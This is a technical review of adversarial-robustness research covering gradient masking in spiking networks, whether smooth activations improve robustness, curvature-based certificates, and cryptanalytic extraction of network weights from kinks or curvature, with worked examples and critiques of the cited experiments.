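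Training that moves neurons' potentials away from their firing thresholds could produce real robustness, because a neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change in potential to change its output. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the potential, a neuron σ from its threshold has a 16% chance of flipping, and one 3σ away has a 0.13% chance. But the same training also shrinks the surrogate gradient that the attacker uses. With the triangular surrogate in *MPD-SGR*, a neuron whose potential is more than 1 from its threshold passes back no gradient, even if a permitted change to the image would make it fire.

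The theory does not establish which effect dominates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expand the network in a Taylor series with a Hessian term and conclude that the size of the Jacobian limits an attack. They assume that the network is continuously differentiable, but a spiking network is not even continuous. Its true Jacobian is zero almost everywhere, so the argument has to use the surrogate Jacobian, which a Taylor expansion does not relate to the change in the real output.

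Both papers also give a bound that treats the network as affine for each pattern of spikes and takes the steepest slope among the patterns within the perturbation budget. This would work for a ReLU network, whose affine pieces join without jumps, but it misses any jump between pieces. For example, if the output steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.1, the slope is 0 on both sides, so the bound is 0 even though the output changes by 1.

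Experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues show how much the result depends on the number of attack steps. The table gives accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Network and training | 7 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, defence alone | 11.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 21.2% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 42.5% | 24.8% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 8.3% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
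| CIFAR-100, both | 12.8% | 8.7% | 6.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the defence adds 21 percentage points to adversarial training after seven attack steps but only 7 points after 40 steps. On CIFAR-100, with a different architecture, the advantage disappears. Under adaptive PGD on another CIFAR-100 network, the defence's lead over an older one based on sparse gradients similarly shrank from 4.5 points after seven steps to 0.3 after 40. These tests used EOT to account for the noisy neurons, but averaged over only three runs.

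Jiang and colleagues used seven steps for their main results, so their figures may fall in the same way. Without adversarial training, their defence raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 0.9% to 20.6%. They checked for gradient masking with a list of five warning signs that goes back to Athalye and colleagues:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- An attack that uses a substitute network works better than one with full access.
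- A larger budget does not make the attack stronger.
- An unlimited budget does not lead to 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.

They reported none of these signs. For the fourth, however, their evidence is that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, whereas an attacker with an unlimited budget should reduce it to 0%. For random sampling, they relied on the success of the gradient attack instead of running a separate search. Their test with Gaussian noise is better evidence because it involves no gradients. Under this noise, their CIFAR-100 network kept 53.0% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for a network with an older regulariser. This supports a real gain in stability, though only against random changes.

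A network can also pass all five tests and still mask its gradients. The tests detect attacks that fail badly, but an attack can improve steadily with more steps and a larger budget while missing many adversarial examples. Attacks using the training surrogate fooled the network with parallel neurons 78.5% of the time, which looks suspicious only because attacks using the adaptive surrogate reached 98.6%.

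Gradient length is even weaker evidence that gradients are not masked. Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, found that an undefended spiking ResNet kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven steps of PGD. The best published defence in their comparison kept 22.7%, although it was far more accurate on clean images (92.7% versus 73.3%). They attribute the robustness to sparse gradients and argue that stable gradient lengths rule out masking. But a surrogate gradient can have a normal length and still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. They acknowledge elsewhere that masked gradients may have influenced their results.

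Replacing max-pooling with average pooling made the gradients denser and lowered a smaller network's accuracy under PGD from 34.3% to 25.7%. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if max-pooling had kept the attack from finding useful directions. Attacking the max-pooling network with average pooling used only in the backward pass would help distinguish the two explanations.

Comparing an attack's results at different perturbation budgets can reveal that it failed. Kang and Baek attacked EMS-YOLO, a spiking object detector, by lowering its total confidence in its detections. Ten steps of PGD removed 75% of the detections with ε = 2/255, 72% with 4/255 and only 29% with 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the attack with the largest budget missed more effective perturbations that it had found with smaller budgets. This is the third warning sign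 on the list, at least when one judges the attack by the detections it removes.

Kang and Baek argue that the gradients are informative, partly because more steps removed more detections. Adaptive PGD with 100 steps removed 89% of detections at 8/255, which shows that the gradients contain some useful information, but also that the ten-step attack was far from the best available. Kang and Baek emphasise that the detector's accuracy score was slightly higher after the stronger attack (0.056 versus 0.042). The attack optimises confidence rather than the accuracy score, so this increase is not very surprising.

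Some robustness in spiking networks survives better attacks. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, adding the older sparse-gradient defence to adversarial training lowered the success rate of adaptive PGD with the training surrogate from 75.4% to 60.8%. Their strongest attack raised these rates to 88.4% and 77.0%, so most of the gap remained. They did not test the two newer defences. Adaptive sharpness would be a natural test for those, because it widens the surrogate for the neurons that the defences push away from their thresholds.

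## Whether smooth activations make networks more robust

Adapting a surrogate's sharpness strengthens an attack without changing the target network. Other researchers put smooth activations in the network itself to try to make it harder to fool. Two easily confused claims support this approach. The first is that smooth activations give attackers better gradients, and the second is that adversarial training produces a more robust network when it uses those gradients.

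If an attack can follow a smooth network's gradients more easily, the network will score lower on a robustness test even if it is no easier to fool, and a ReLU network will look more robust than it is. A comparison of activations therefore measures the attack's effectiveness as well as the networks' robustness, unless its design separates the two.

### Smoothing only the backward pass

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that ReLU weakens adversarial training because its slope jumps at zero. Each training update uses the gradient with respect to the image to create the attacked example, and the gradient with respect to the weights to learn from it. A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is −0.05 contributes nothing to either gradient, although a small increase in that sum would activate it. Softplus with a sharpness of 10 gives the same neuron a slope of 0.38.

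To test whether smoother gradients make networks more robust, "Smooth Adversarial Training" trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ReLU in the forward pass and softplus's slope in some of the backward passes. The attack used one PGD step in training and 200 in testing, with a budget of 4/255 in both.

| Where softplus replaced ReLU | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
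| Backward pass of the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Backward pass of the weight update | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both backward passes | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| All forward and backward passes | About the same | 38.7% |

The first four networks have the same architecture, so the differences between them come from the weights they learned. Better gradients for the attack added 1.5 points and better gradients for the weight update added 2.8, so most of the gain did not depend on stronger attacks. Xie and colleagues did not try the reverse arrangement, with softplus in the forward pass and ReLU's slope in the backward pass.

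They tested the first claim separately by changing only the attack on trained ReLU networks. Using softplus's slope in a one-step PGD attack lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% for a normally trained network and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one. A second PGD step during training can partly substitute for better gradients, but it raised robustness by only 0.6 points and doubled the attack's computation. Training for twice as long raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robustness by 1.8 points.

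SiLU performed best, reaching 42.3% accuracy under PGD when it replaced ReLU everywhere. This was 9.3 points higher than ReLU and 3.6 points higher than softplus. Softplus is also smooth, so smoothness alone cannot explain SiLU's 3.6-point lead over it.

A smooth function in the forward pass also gives the test attack smooth gradients. That should help the attacker, so it cannot explain why the smooth networks scored higher. The SiLU network's accuracy also levelled off as the attack got longer, falling from 48.7% after five steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. An attack on differences between logits would have been a useful further check, since SOAR looked robust under PGD but not under such an attack.

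Two more experiments tested the effect of the kink. SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs but rises smoothly from zero, reached 40.3% robustness, so the gain does not require nonzero outputs for negative inputs. The other experiment used ELU, which equals a(eˣ − 1) for negative x and has equal left and right slopes at zero only if a = 1. Raising a to 2 lowered robustness from 41.1% to 33.2%, whereas CELU, a version whose slopes at zero match for every a, lost only 0.5 points.

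Xie and colleagues treat this as further evidence against kinks. But ELU with a = 2 is also up to twice as steep as CELU, so each neuron can amplify a perturbation more. The experiment does not separate the effect of this steepness from the effect of the kink.

### Different rankings on CIFAR-10

The results are less favourable to smooth activations on CIFAR-10, where Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus and GELU still beat ReLU, but SiLU and ELU did much worse. SiLU and ELU also had higher training error than ReLU, by 4.1% and 10.6% respectively, so these networks had trouble fitting even the training examples.

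*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* also used ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, compared eleven activations in a modified ResNet-18 and concluded that ReLU usually performs best. They trained on PGD examples but ranked the activations by accuracy under FGSM.

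The table shows each activation's accuracy under attack minus ReLU's in the same experiment, in percentage points. Dang and colleagues trained every network twice, once with a fixed learning rate and once with a falling one.

| Activation | Xie and colleagues, ImageNet, PGD | Xie and colleagues, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | *Why the Maximum Second Derivative*, CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Dang and colleagues, FGSM, fixed rate | Dang and colleagues, FGSM, falling rate |
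|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | +5.7 (sharpness 10) | +2.3 | +3.2 (sharpness 28) | −18.2 | +8.2 |
| GELU | At least +5.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 | −29.7 | −13.1 |
| SiLU | +9.3 | Negative | −3.3 | −29.1 | −5.2 |
| ELU | +8.1 | Negative | −8.3 | Not tested | Not tested |

The two AutoAttack columns agree well. On CIFAR-10, softplus improves robustness, GELU makes little difference, and SiLU and ELU reduce it. These results conflict with those on ImageNet, where SiLU and ELU did best. Xie and colleagues suggest that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings, but nobody has shown that different settings would reverse the ranking.

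The FGSM results are inconsistent even with each other. ReLU's score fell from 68.0% to 50.7% when only the learning-rate schedule changed. In another experiment, with 14 PGD steps per training example, CELU scored 63.9% and ReLU scored 54.9%.

A more basic problem with the evaluation is that the attack doesn't account for the Gaussian noise that Dang and colleagues add to the attacked images before classifying them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about three times the attack's budget of 8/255. An attacker who knew about the noise would average gradients over it, as EOT does, so part of the measured robustness comes from using a weaker attack.

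In another part of the paper, ten participants jointly train a network. Its accuracy is 66.2% on clean images, 51.5% under FGSM and 77% under PGD. PGD should not make a network more accurate, so either these figures come from different sets of images or the attack did not work properly. These results are poor evidence that ReLU networks are more robust.

Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness as Architecture*, studied networks that rate image quality, where the attacker tries to raise the rating. They replaced ReLU either throughout a network or only in layers without pretrained weights. Replacing it everywhere consistently improved robustness but sometimes made the ratings agree less with human ratings. Replacing it only in the new layers could avoid this loss of agreement, but these models have few such layers, and the change improved their robustness little. They judged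 that smooth activations are not a strong defence on their own, though they sometimes help when combined with a defensive training method.

Their attacks included PGD with one or eight steps of 1/255, for budgets of up to 10/255. Eight steps in the same direction cover only 8/255, so PGD could not use all of the largest budget. The mixed results also provide little evidence about the mechanism that Xie and colleagues propose, because a network that never trains on attacked images cannot benefit from better attacks during training.

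### The preferred range for the second derivative

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* argues that networks are most robust when the maximum second derivative of their activation function is neither too small nor too large. It tests softplus, SiLU and a more complicated function related to both, each with an adjustable sharpness α from 1 to 50. Their maximum second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α respectively. When accuracy is plotted against the maximum second derivative, the three curves nearly coincide below 15, and all peak between 4 and 10.

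The peak appeared in the same range with three adversarial training methods, with a wider network and on CIFAR-100. At a maximum of 7, the sharpened SiLU had 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.4% for ReLU, and was 2 points more accurate on clean images. Each setting had only one training run, but chance is unlikely to explain three similar curves. AutoAttack includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so the improvement probably reflects a change in the network.

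GELU's maximum second derivative is only about 0.8, well below this range. A sharper version, xΦ(αx), would fall within the range for α between about 5 and 12.5, but the paper did not test this version. ELU fits the pattern poorly. Its maximum second derivative is 1, higher than GELU's, but it had the lowest robustness, at 43.1%.

The ImageNet results fit even less well. SiLU, with a maximum curvature of 0.5, beat a softplus with a maximum of 2.5, contrary to the paper's claim that more curvature helps below 4. SmoothReLU ranked between them, and its second derivative just right of zero was 400 at the start of training, before the network adjusted it.

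A preference for sharper activations need not conflict with CURE and SOAR, which penalise the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. A sharper activation may not increase that curvature very much, because softplus's slope rises from 0 to 1 whatever its sharpness, and a larger α only concentrates the bend in a narrower range. If the neurons' weighted sums follow a standard normal distribution, raising α from 1 to 28 multiplies softplus's maximum second derivative by 28, from 0.25 to 7, but only about doubles the average, from 0.21 to 0.40.

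The maximum also depends on the scale of the weights. All three activations satisfy

σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx)/α.

A neuron with sharpness α therefore computes the same function as one with sharpness 1 whose incoming weights and bias are α times larger and whose outgoing weights are α times smaller. A higher α does not let the network represent more functions, which undercuts the paper's explanation that too little curvature limits expressive power. But α does change where training starts and which solutions a penalty on large weights favours, so the range from 4 to 10 may be specific to how these networks initialise and normalise their weights.

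The explanation for the upper limit concerns the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. Its diagonal entries were smallest, on average, when the activation's maximum was between 4 and 10, and other researchers have linked flatter minima to better robustness on new images. However, the measurements used normally trained networks, so the explanation remains untested in adversarial training, where it is supposed to apply. The difference could matter because the prediction error multiplies the activation's second derivative in the derivation, and that error is usually much larger in adversarial training.

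In *RCR-AF*, an overlapping group of researchers (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already explained the benefit differently. They proposed the activation ln(1 + e^(−αx))/α + x, which is softplus written another way, and limited the size of its input. They argued that a larger α lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. This does not explain why robustness would decline once α is too large.

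### Smoothing the loss against sparse attacks

Smooth activations do not make adversarial training a smooth problem. The training loss is the loss at the worst permitted input, and that input can change abruptly as the weights change. Logistic regression shows this in its simplest form. With labels y = ±1 and a max-norm budget ε, its worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(−y w·x + ε‖w‖₁)),

which can have a kink where a weight is zero, although the model itself is analytic. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proved that the gradient of the adversarial loss can fail to be Lipschitz at some points, and that the loss's smoothness depends on the attacker's constraints.

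The problem is worse when an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* points out that a slight change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels. Training on CIFAR-10 with a one-step attack again led to catastrophic overfitting, and the network had 0.0% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack limited to 20 pixels.

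The one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels. Shrinking its perturbations towards the original image, which changes the same pixels by less, still left accuracy at 69% or more. Adjusting only the step size therefore does not solve the problem.

The paper smooths the loss instead of the activation, in two ways. A trade-off loss adds the loss on the clean image to the loss on the attacked one. Soft labels replace the single correct class with probabilities, such as an average of the network's earlier predictions. All the networks below were trained with one-step attacks.

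| Training | Accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Attacked examples only | 0.0% |
| With trade-off loss | 2.6% |
| With soft labels from earlier predictions | 29.3% |
| With trade-off loss and soft labels from clean images | 31.0% |
| With trade-off loss, both kinds of soft label and added noise | 63.0% |

Twenty-step training with the same additions reached 65.5% but took more than six times as long. The gain reflects real robustness rather than a failure of gradient-based attacks, since a random search that uses no gradients left the best one-step network with 65.4% accuracy, only slightly more than the full set of attacks did.

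The theory only partly explains this success. According to its theorems, the trade-off loss reduces the jumps in the weight gradient, while soft labels reduce only how fast the loss itself can change. Yet in the experiment, soft labels helped far more than the trade-off loss. Soft labels also discourage extreme confidence, which may matter as much as smoothness.

### A guaranteed radius from bounded curvature

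A robustness certificate does not depend on the strength of an attack, because it guarantees that no perturbation below a certain length changes the prediction. Singla and Feizi derive one from a bound on the input Hessian in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*.

Let f be the margin between the correct class's logit and another class's, and suppose that the eigenvalues of its Hessian lie between m and M at every input, with m negative. An attacker who starts at x₀ has to reach the boundary where f(x) = 0. For a number η ≥ 0, consider the function

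½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x).

Because f is zero on the boundary, this function equals half the squared distance from x₀ there. Its minimum over all inputs, d, is therefore at most half the squared distance to the nearest boundary point, so no perturbation shorter than √(2d) can reach the boundary.

Finding that minimum is usually hard because f is not convex. But the function being minimised has Hessian I + η∇²f, whose eigenvalues are at least 1 + ηm. If η is at most −1/m, none of these eigenvalues is negative, so the function is convex and ordinary optimisation finds the minimum. The method then searches this range for the η that gives the largest d. If the minimising point lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest adversarial example.

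For the margin 0.2 − softplus(x − 0.1) with x₀ = 0, a softplus sharpness of 10 gives m = −2.5, so η can be as large as 0.4. At η = 0.33, the minimising point is x = 0.285, where the margin reaches zero. With a sharpness of 100, m is −25 and η can be at most 0.04. The guaranteed radius is only 0.126, although the boundary is 0.3 away.

As softplus approaches ReLU, the guaranteed radius shrinks to zero because ReLU has no finite curvature bound m. Treating ReLU's second derivative as zero would not help, because nothing would then limit the radius, much as with the Hessian version of CLEVER. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi instead find a quadratic lower bound on the margin.

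One way to bound the eigenvalues of the Hessian in a smooth network with one hidden layer is to assume every neuron has the most extreme second derivative its activation allows. For deeper networks, the method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, which makes the bound much looser. The bound is a differentiable function of the weights, so it can also be penalised during training.

The table gives the average certified Euclidean radius for sigmoid networks on 150 correctly classified MNIST images.

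| Layers | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Penalty and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.847 | 1.547 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 1.078 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 1.053 | 1.062 |

A change of length 1.5 spread evenly over an MNIST image alters each pixel by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. CROWN, an older method that bounds slopes instead of curvature, certified radii of 0.20 to 0.28 for the normally trained networks, so it did better on the two deeper networks.

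Those radii may be small partly because Singla and Feizi define the certificate as the distance from x₀ to the minimising point. This distance is also a valid guarantee, but it can be much smaller than √(2d). In the example with a sharpness of 100, it is 0.000002 instead of 0.126.

With stronger penalties, they found the provably closest adversarial example for 44%, 23% and 20% of images on networks of two, three and four layers, compared with at most 2.2% without a penalty. They suggest that smooth activations can be critical for strong guarantees, partly because exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and exact answers were often possible for the ReLU networks that Croce and colleagues trained to have large linear regions.

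One comparison in the paper isolates the activation by using CROWN-IBP, a training method that works with both ReLU and softplus. With two layers, it certified 45.0% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58 with ReLU and 42.4% with softplus. ReLU was also about 2.5 points ahead with three and four layers. The curvature method certified 69.8% with two layers and softplus. Softplus alone therefore didn't improve the results, but it made a better certificate and penalty possible.

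The same certificate would give weak guarantees for the activations that did best under AutoAttack. With the weights held fixed, raising softplus's maximum second derivative from 0.25 to 7 makes the curvature bound 28 times larger, which shortens the guaranteed radius by a factor of about five where the margin's gradient is small. The network may be no easier to fool, because the bound covers the worst case, in which every neuron is at its point of greatest curvature at once.

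## Recovering weights from kinks or curvature

ReLU's kinks can mislead an attacker who follows gradients, but they help in model extraction, where the attacker tries to recover the network's weights. The weights can be valuable in themselves, and an attacker who has them can also compute the gradients that FGSM and PGD need.

### The change in gradient at a kink

Take a network with one hidden layer and a single output:

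f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c.

The gradient of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with respect to its input is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the active neurons, where wⱼ is neuron j's input weight vector and vⱼ is its scalar output weight. If the input crosses the kink of neuron j and no other, the gradient gains or loses the term vⱼwⱼ, so the change in gradient is proportional to that neuron's weight vector. The exact Hessian is zero on both sides of the kink, so the attacker has to measure curvature with a finite step that spans it.

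Suppose the attacker can see only the difference between the two logits of the earlier two-input network:

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1).

The attacker compares slopes at different points along a line. If two slopes differ, a kink lies between them, and the attacker locates it by repeatedly halving the interval. On the line x₂ = 1.4, for example, the slope changes from −1 to 1 at x₁ = 0.7. The attacker then uses small differences in the output to estimate the full gradient just to the left and right of the kink.

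| Kink | Gradient to the left | Gradient to the right | Change | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 1.4) | (−1, −2) | (1, −3) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| (0.6, 0.2) | (2, −1) | (1, −3) | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |

The neuron's weighted sum plus its bias is zero at the kink, so the bias is −w·x. This gives a bias of 0 for the first neuron and, using the measured weights, 1 for the second.

The weights and bias recovered for the second neuron have the wrong sign because its output weight is −1. An unknown positive scale would not matter, since the next layer can compensate for it, but a reversed sign makes the neuron active on the wrong side of its kink. To find the sign, the attacker changes this neuron's weighted sum while keeping the other neuron's fixed. Moving from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.4) lowers f from 1 to 0.5, but moving to (0.5, 0) leaves it at 1. The neuron is therefore inactive at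 (0.5, 0), so its weights must be (1, 2) and its bias −1. Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, they can find the output weights by solving a system of linear equations.

### Extracting deeper networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this method to deeper networks by recovering one layer at a time. A kink found on a random line may come from a neuron in any layer. The attack computes a weight vector from each kink as if it came from the first layer, and keeps the vectors that turn up more than once. Kinks from deeper layers give inconsistent vectors because the set of active first-layer neurons varies from kink to kink.

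Once the first layer is known, the attacker can compute its outputs and repeat the process on the second. About half the first-layer neurons are inactive at any given kink, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attack combines partial weight vectors from several kinks of the same second-layer neuron. It also has to refine its estimates, because an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second, which is enough to make recovery of the third fail.

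The largest extracted network had 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters. The attack made about 3 million queries and took less than an hour, and the copy's output was never off by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An older method needed only 1.2 million queries for a network of the same size, but some of its weights were off by almost 0.3. The deeper extracted networks were much smaller, with at most 4,020 parameters.

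Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real-valued input and sees the raw output, computed in 64-bit arithmetic. If a layer is wider than its input, there may be no way to change one neuron's weighted sum alone, which the sign test requires. The attack then has to search through combinations of signs, which takes exponential time.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced that search with faster methods. One nudges the input so that the target neuron's weighted sum changes much more than those of its neighbours. The output usually, but not always, changes more if the target neuron is active, so the attacker takes a vote over many kinks. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that this vote often gets some signs wrong, and one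 wrong sign can ruin the recovery of later layers. They also found that the kink method itself fails on networks whose layers widen sharply.

Their own attack targets PReLU, a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is learned in training. The original sign test fails on PReLU because a neuron's output keeps changing on the negative side. But this also makes hidden weights easier to recover. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer of a leaky ReLU network and none in the ReLU version. Their experiment gave the attacker access to gradients, hidden activations and the true parameters, so it compares the two activation functions under conditions very favourable to the attacker.

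### Extraction from labels alone

Most deployed classifiers do not return raw outputs. An attacker who sees only the predicted class cannot observe small changes in slope, but can still locate the boundary between two classes. This boundary is flat within a linear region and bends where it meets a neuron's kink. With d inputs, each bend is a flat piece of dimension d − 2 that lies in the neuron's kink hyperplane. Two different bends on the same first-layer hyperplane determine that hyperplane, which is perpendicular to the neuron's weight vector.

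In 2025, Carlini and others used this idea in an attack they said runs in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo questioned that claim in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), because it assumes that the attacker can find kinks for every neuron with a polynomial number of queries. In trained networks, they found neurons that stayed active under nearly every query, and the number of queries needed to switch some of them off grew exponentially with depth. The attack can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output, but an always-active neuron feeds the next layer, so leaving it out introduces errors that stop the attack.

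An attacker can infer the missing neuron's contribution from kinks in the next layer. The recovered network may not have the original weights, but it gives the same outputs as long as the neuron stays active. This is a weaker result than recovering the weights, but matching the function on nearly all inputs is probably all that most attackers want.

A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, used labels alone to extract networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Earlier sign-recovery experiments on trained networks had used the target's internal state, but this method recovers signs from the bends that the attacker has already collected. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it got 506 of 510 signs right, excluding neurons that never switch.

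The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but this figure does not directly measure agreement on images.

### A defence that makes neurons alike

If two neurons switch within the same measurement, the attacker sees a mixture of their weight vectors. In the two-input network, both kinks pass through (0.2, 0.4). A step there that switches on both neurons changes the gradient by (1, −3), which is neither neuron's weight vector.

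In 2025, Kurian and Aysu proposed TraintoDefend, a defence that is meant to cause such mixtures. It penalises differences between the weights of selected pairs of neurons during training, in the hope that similar neurons will switch together. Existing attacks failed to extract the defended networks within 48 hours.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, showed that the attacks had failed for another reason. At a first-layer kink of neuron i, a measurement that moves the input by ±ε in direction u also crosses the kink of neuron j only if

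|wⱼ·x + bⱼ| < ε |wⱼ·u|.

A small enough ε avoids the second crossing, however similar the weights are, unless neuron j is also exactly at its kink. Across six defended MNIST networks, none of about 1.6 million measurements crossed two first-layer kinks at a step of 10⁻⁴·⁵ (about 0.00003), compared with about 1% at a step of 0.001.

The old attack measured the weight vectors correctly but grouped them incorrectly. It treated two measurements as the same neuron if as few as ten of their 784 normalised weights agreed, so neurons trained to be alike ended up in one group. SimBreak, the new grouping rule, compares all the weights that both measurements contain and also checks the bias. It raised first-layer recovery from 0% to 100% on all six networks, with relative errors of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The experiment covers weights up to sign in the first layer only, which is the layer the defence was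 meant to protect. The defence's original evaluation, like those of many evasion defences, had relied on attacks that were not adapted to it.

### The Hessian of a smooth block

Attacks that search for kinks don't work on smooth activations. Carlini and colleagues wrote that an activation that is not piecewise linear would prevent their attack, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* excludes sigmoid because it has no kinks. But a smooth activation has curvature, which also depends on the weights.

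Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, attack the feed-forward block of a transformer, which consists of a linear layer, an activation φ such as GELU or SiLU, and another linear layer. Let s(x) be any fixed weighted sum of the block's outputs. It has the form

s(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + constant,

where aⱼ combines neuron j's output weights. Differentiating once brings out a factor wⱼ, and differentiating again brings out another:

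∇s(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ′(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼ

H(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ.

The Hessian is thus a weighted sum of the matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ. The coefficients depend on the input and on the chosen combination of outputs, but the matrices do not. (The Hessian of a ReLU classifier's loss comes from the softmax and the logarithm instead.)

At the origin, the two-input network's weighted sums are 0 and −1. If the network uses GELU instead of ReLU, the activation's second derivatives at those values are 0.80 and 0.24. The Hessian of the difference between the logits is then 0.80·w₁w₁ᵀ − 0.24·w₂w₂ᵀ, with rows (2.95, −2.08) and (−2.08, −0.17). Its eigenvectors point along (2, −1) and (1, 2), the directions of the two weight vectors, so one Hessian reveals both directions.

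This works only because the two weight vectors are perpendicular. In general, the eigenvectors of a single Hessian are not the weight vectors, and a block with more neurons than inputs has too many weight vectors for them all to be perpendicular. The attack therefore collects several Hessians with different coefficients and searches for one set of directions that fits them all. It cannot determine a weight vector's sign, because w and −w give the same matrix, or its length, because a change in the coefficient can offset a change in length.

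### Results for GELU and SiLU

The target blocks came from small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, with 64 inputs and outputs and 128 hidden neurons per block. Estimating a full Hessian from outputs takes one query at the centre, two for each diagonal entry and four for each pair of inputs, or 8,193 in total. Each query returns all 64 outputs, so the attacker can compute Hessians for many combinations of outputs from the same 8,193 queries.

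Counting unknowns shows that at least five Hessians are necessary. With four, the search fitted the data well but found the wrong directions, whose average absolute cosine with the true ones was about 0.53. With 16, the average rose to 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU. A cosine of 0.92 is still an angle of about 23 degrees, so this recovery is far less exact than the kink attack's.

Hasan and Vassilev then built a substitute block. They kept the recovered directions fixed and fitted the remaining parameters, slightly more than half of the total, to the real block's outputs on 12,000 further inputs. When the substitute replaced the real block in the otherwise unchanged classifier, the predicted class matched the original's for 92.8% of images with GELU and 95.0% with SiLU. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points, respectively.

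These percentages are weaker evidence about the weights than the cosines are, because the substitute replaces only one of the classifier's four feed-forward blocks and the fitting might have partly compensated for poor directions. A control with random directions would show how much the recovered ones contributed. Hasan and Vassilev, as well as Biswas and colleagues, stress that agreement between predictions does not establish that an attacker has found the parameters.

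### Why the curvature attack does not carry over to ReLU

A ReLU block has φ″ = 0 everywhere except at the kinks, so every coefficient in the Hessian formula is zero away from them. Hasan and Vassilev state as a corollary that the curvature signal is zero almost everywhere for any piecewise linear activation.

An attacker who estimates the Hessian from finite differences can still get a nonzero answer if the queries fall on both sides of a kink, but it may not be a multiple of wwᵀ, as the attack expects. For one ReLU neuron with weights w = (2, −1), output weight 1 and an input exactly on its kink, a step of h gives a matrix with rows (2, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), all divided by h. This is not proportional to wwᵀ, which has rows (4, −2) and (−2, 1). The estimate also grows without limit as h shrinks, whereas for GELU it converges to the true Hessian.

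Hasan and Vassilev therefore treat ReLU as a case for kink-based attacks. In principle, an attacker could restore the wwᵀ form by smoothing the block with Gaussian noise, as SmoothHess does, but that would take many more queries.

### Choosing the difference step

Even for a smooth block, the finite-difference estimate depends on the step h. Its error has two parts:

error ≤ C₁M₄h² + C₂τ/h².

M₄ bounds the fourth derivatives, τ is the largest error in any observed output, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The step must be small enough to avoid averaging the curvature over too wide a range, but large enough that rounding or noise doesn't dominate the differences between outputs.

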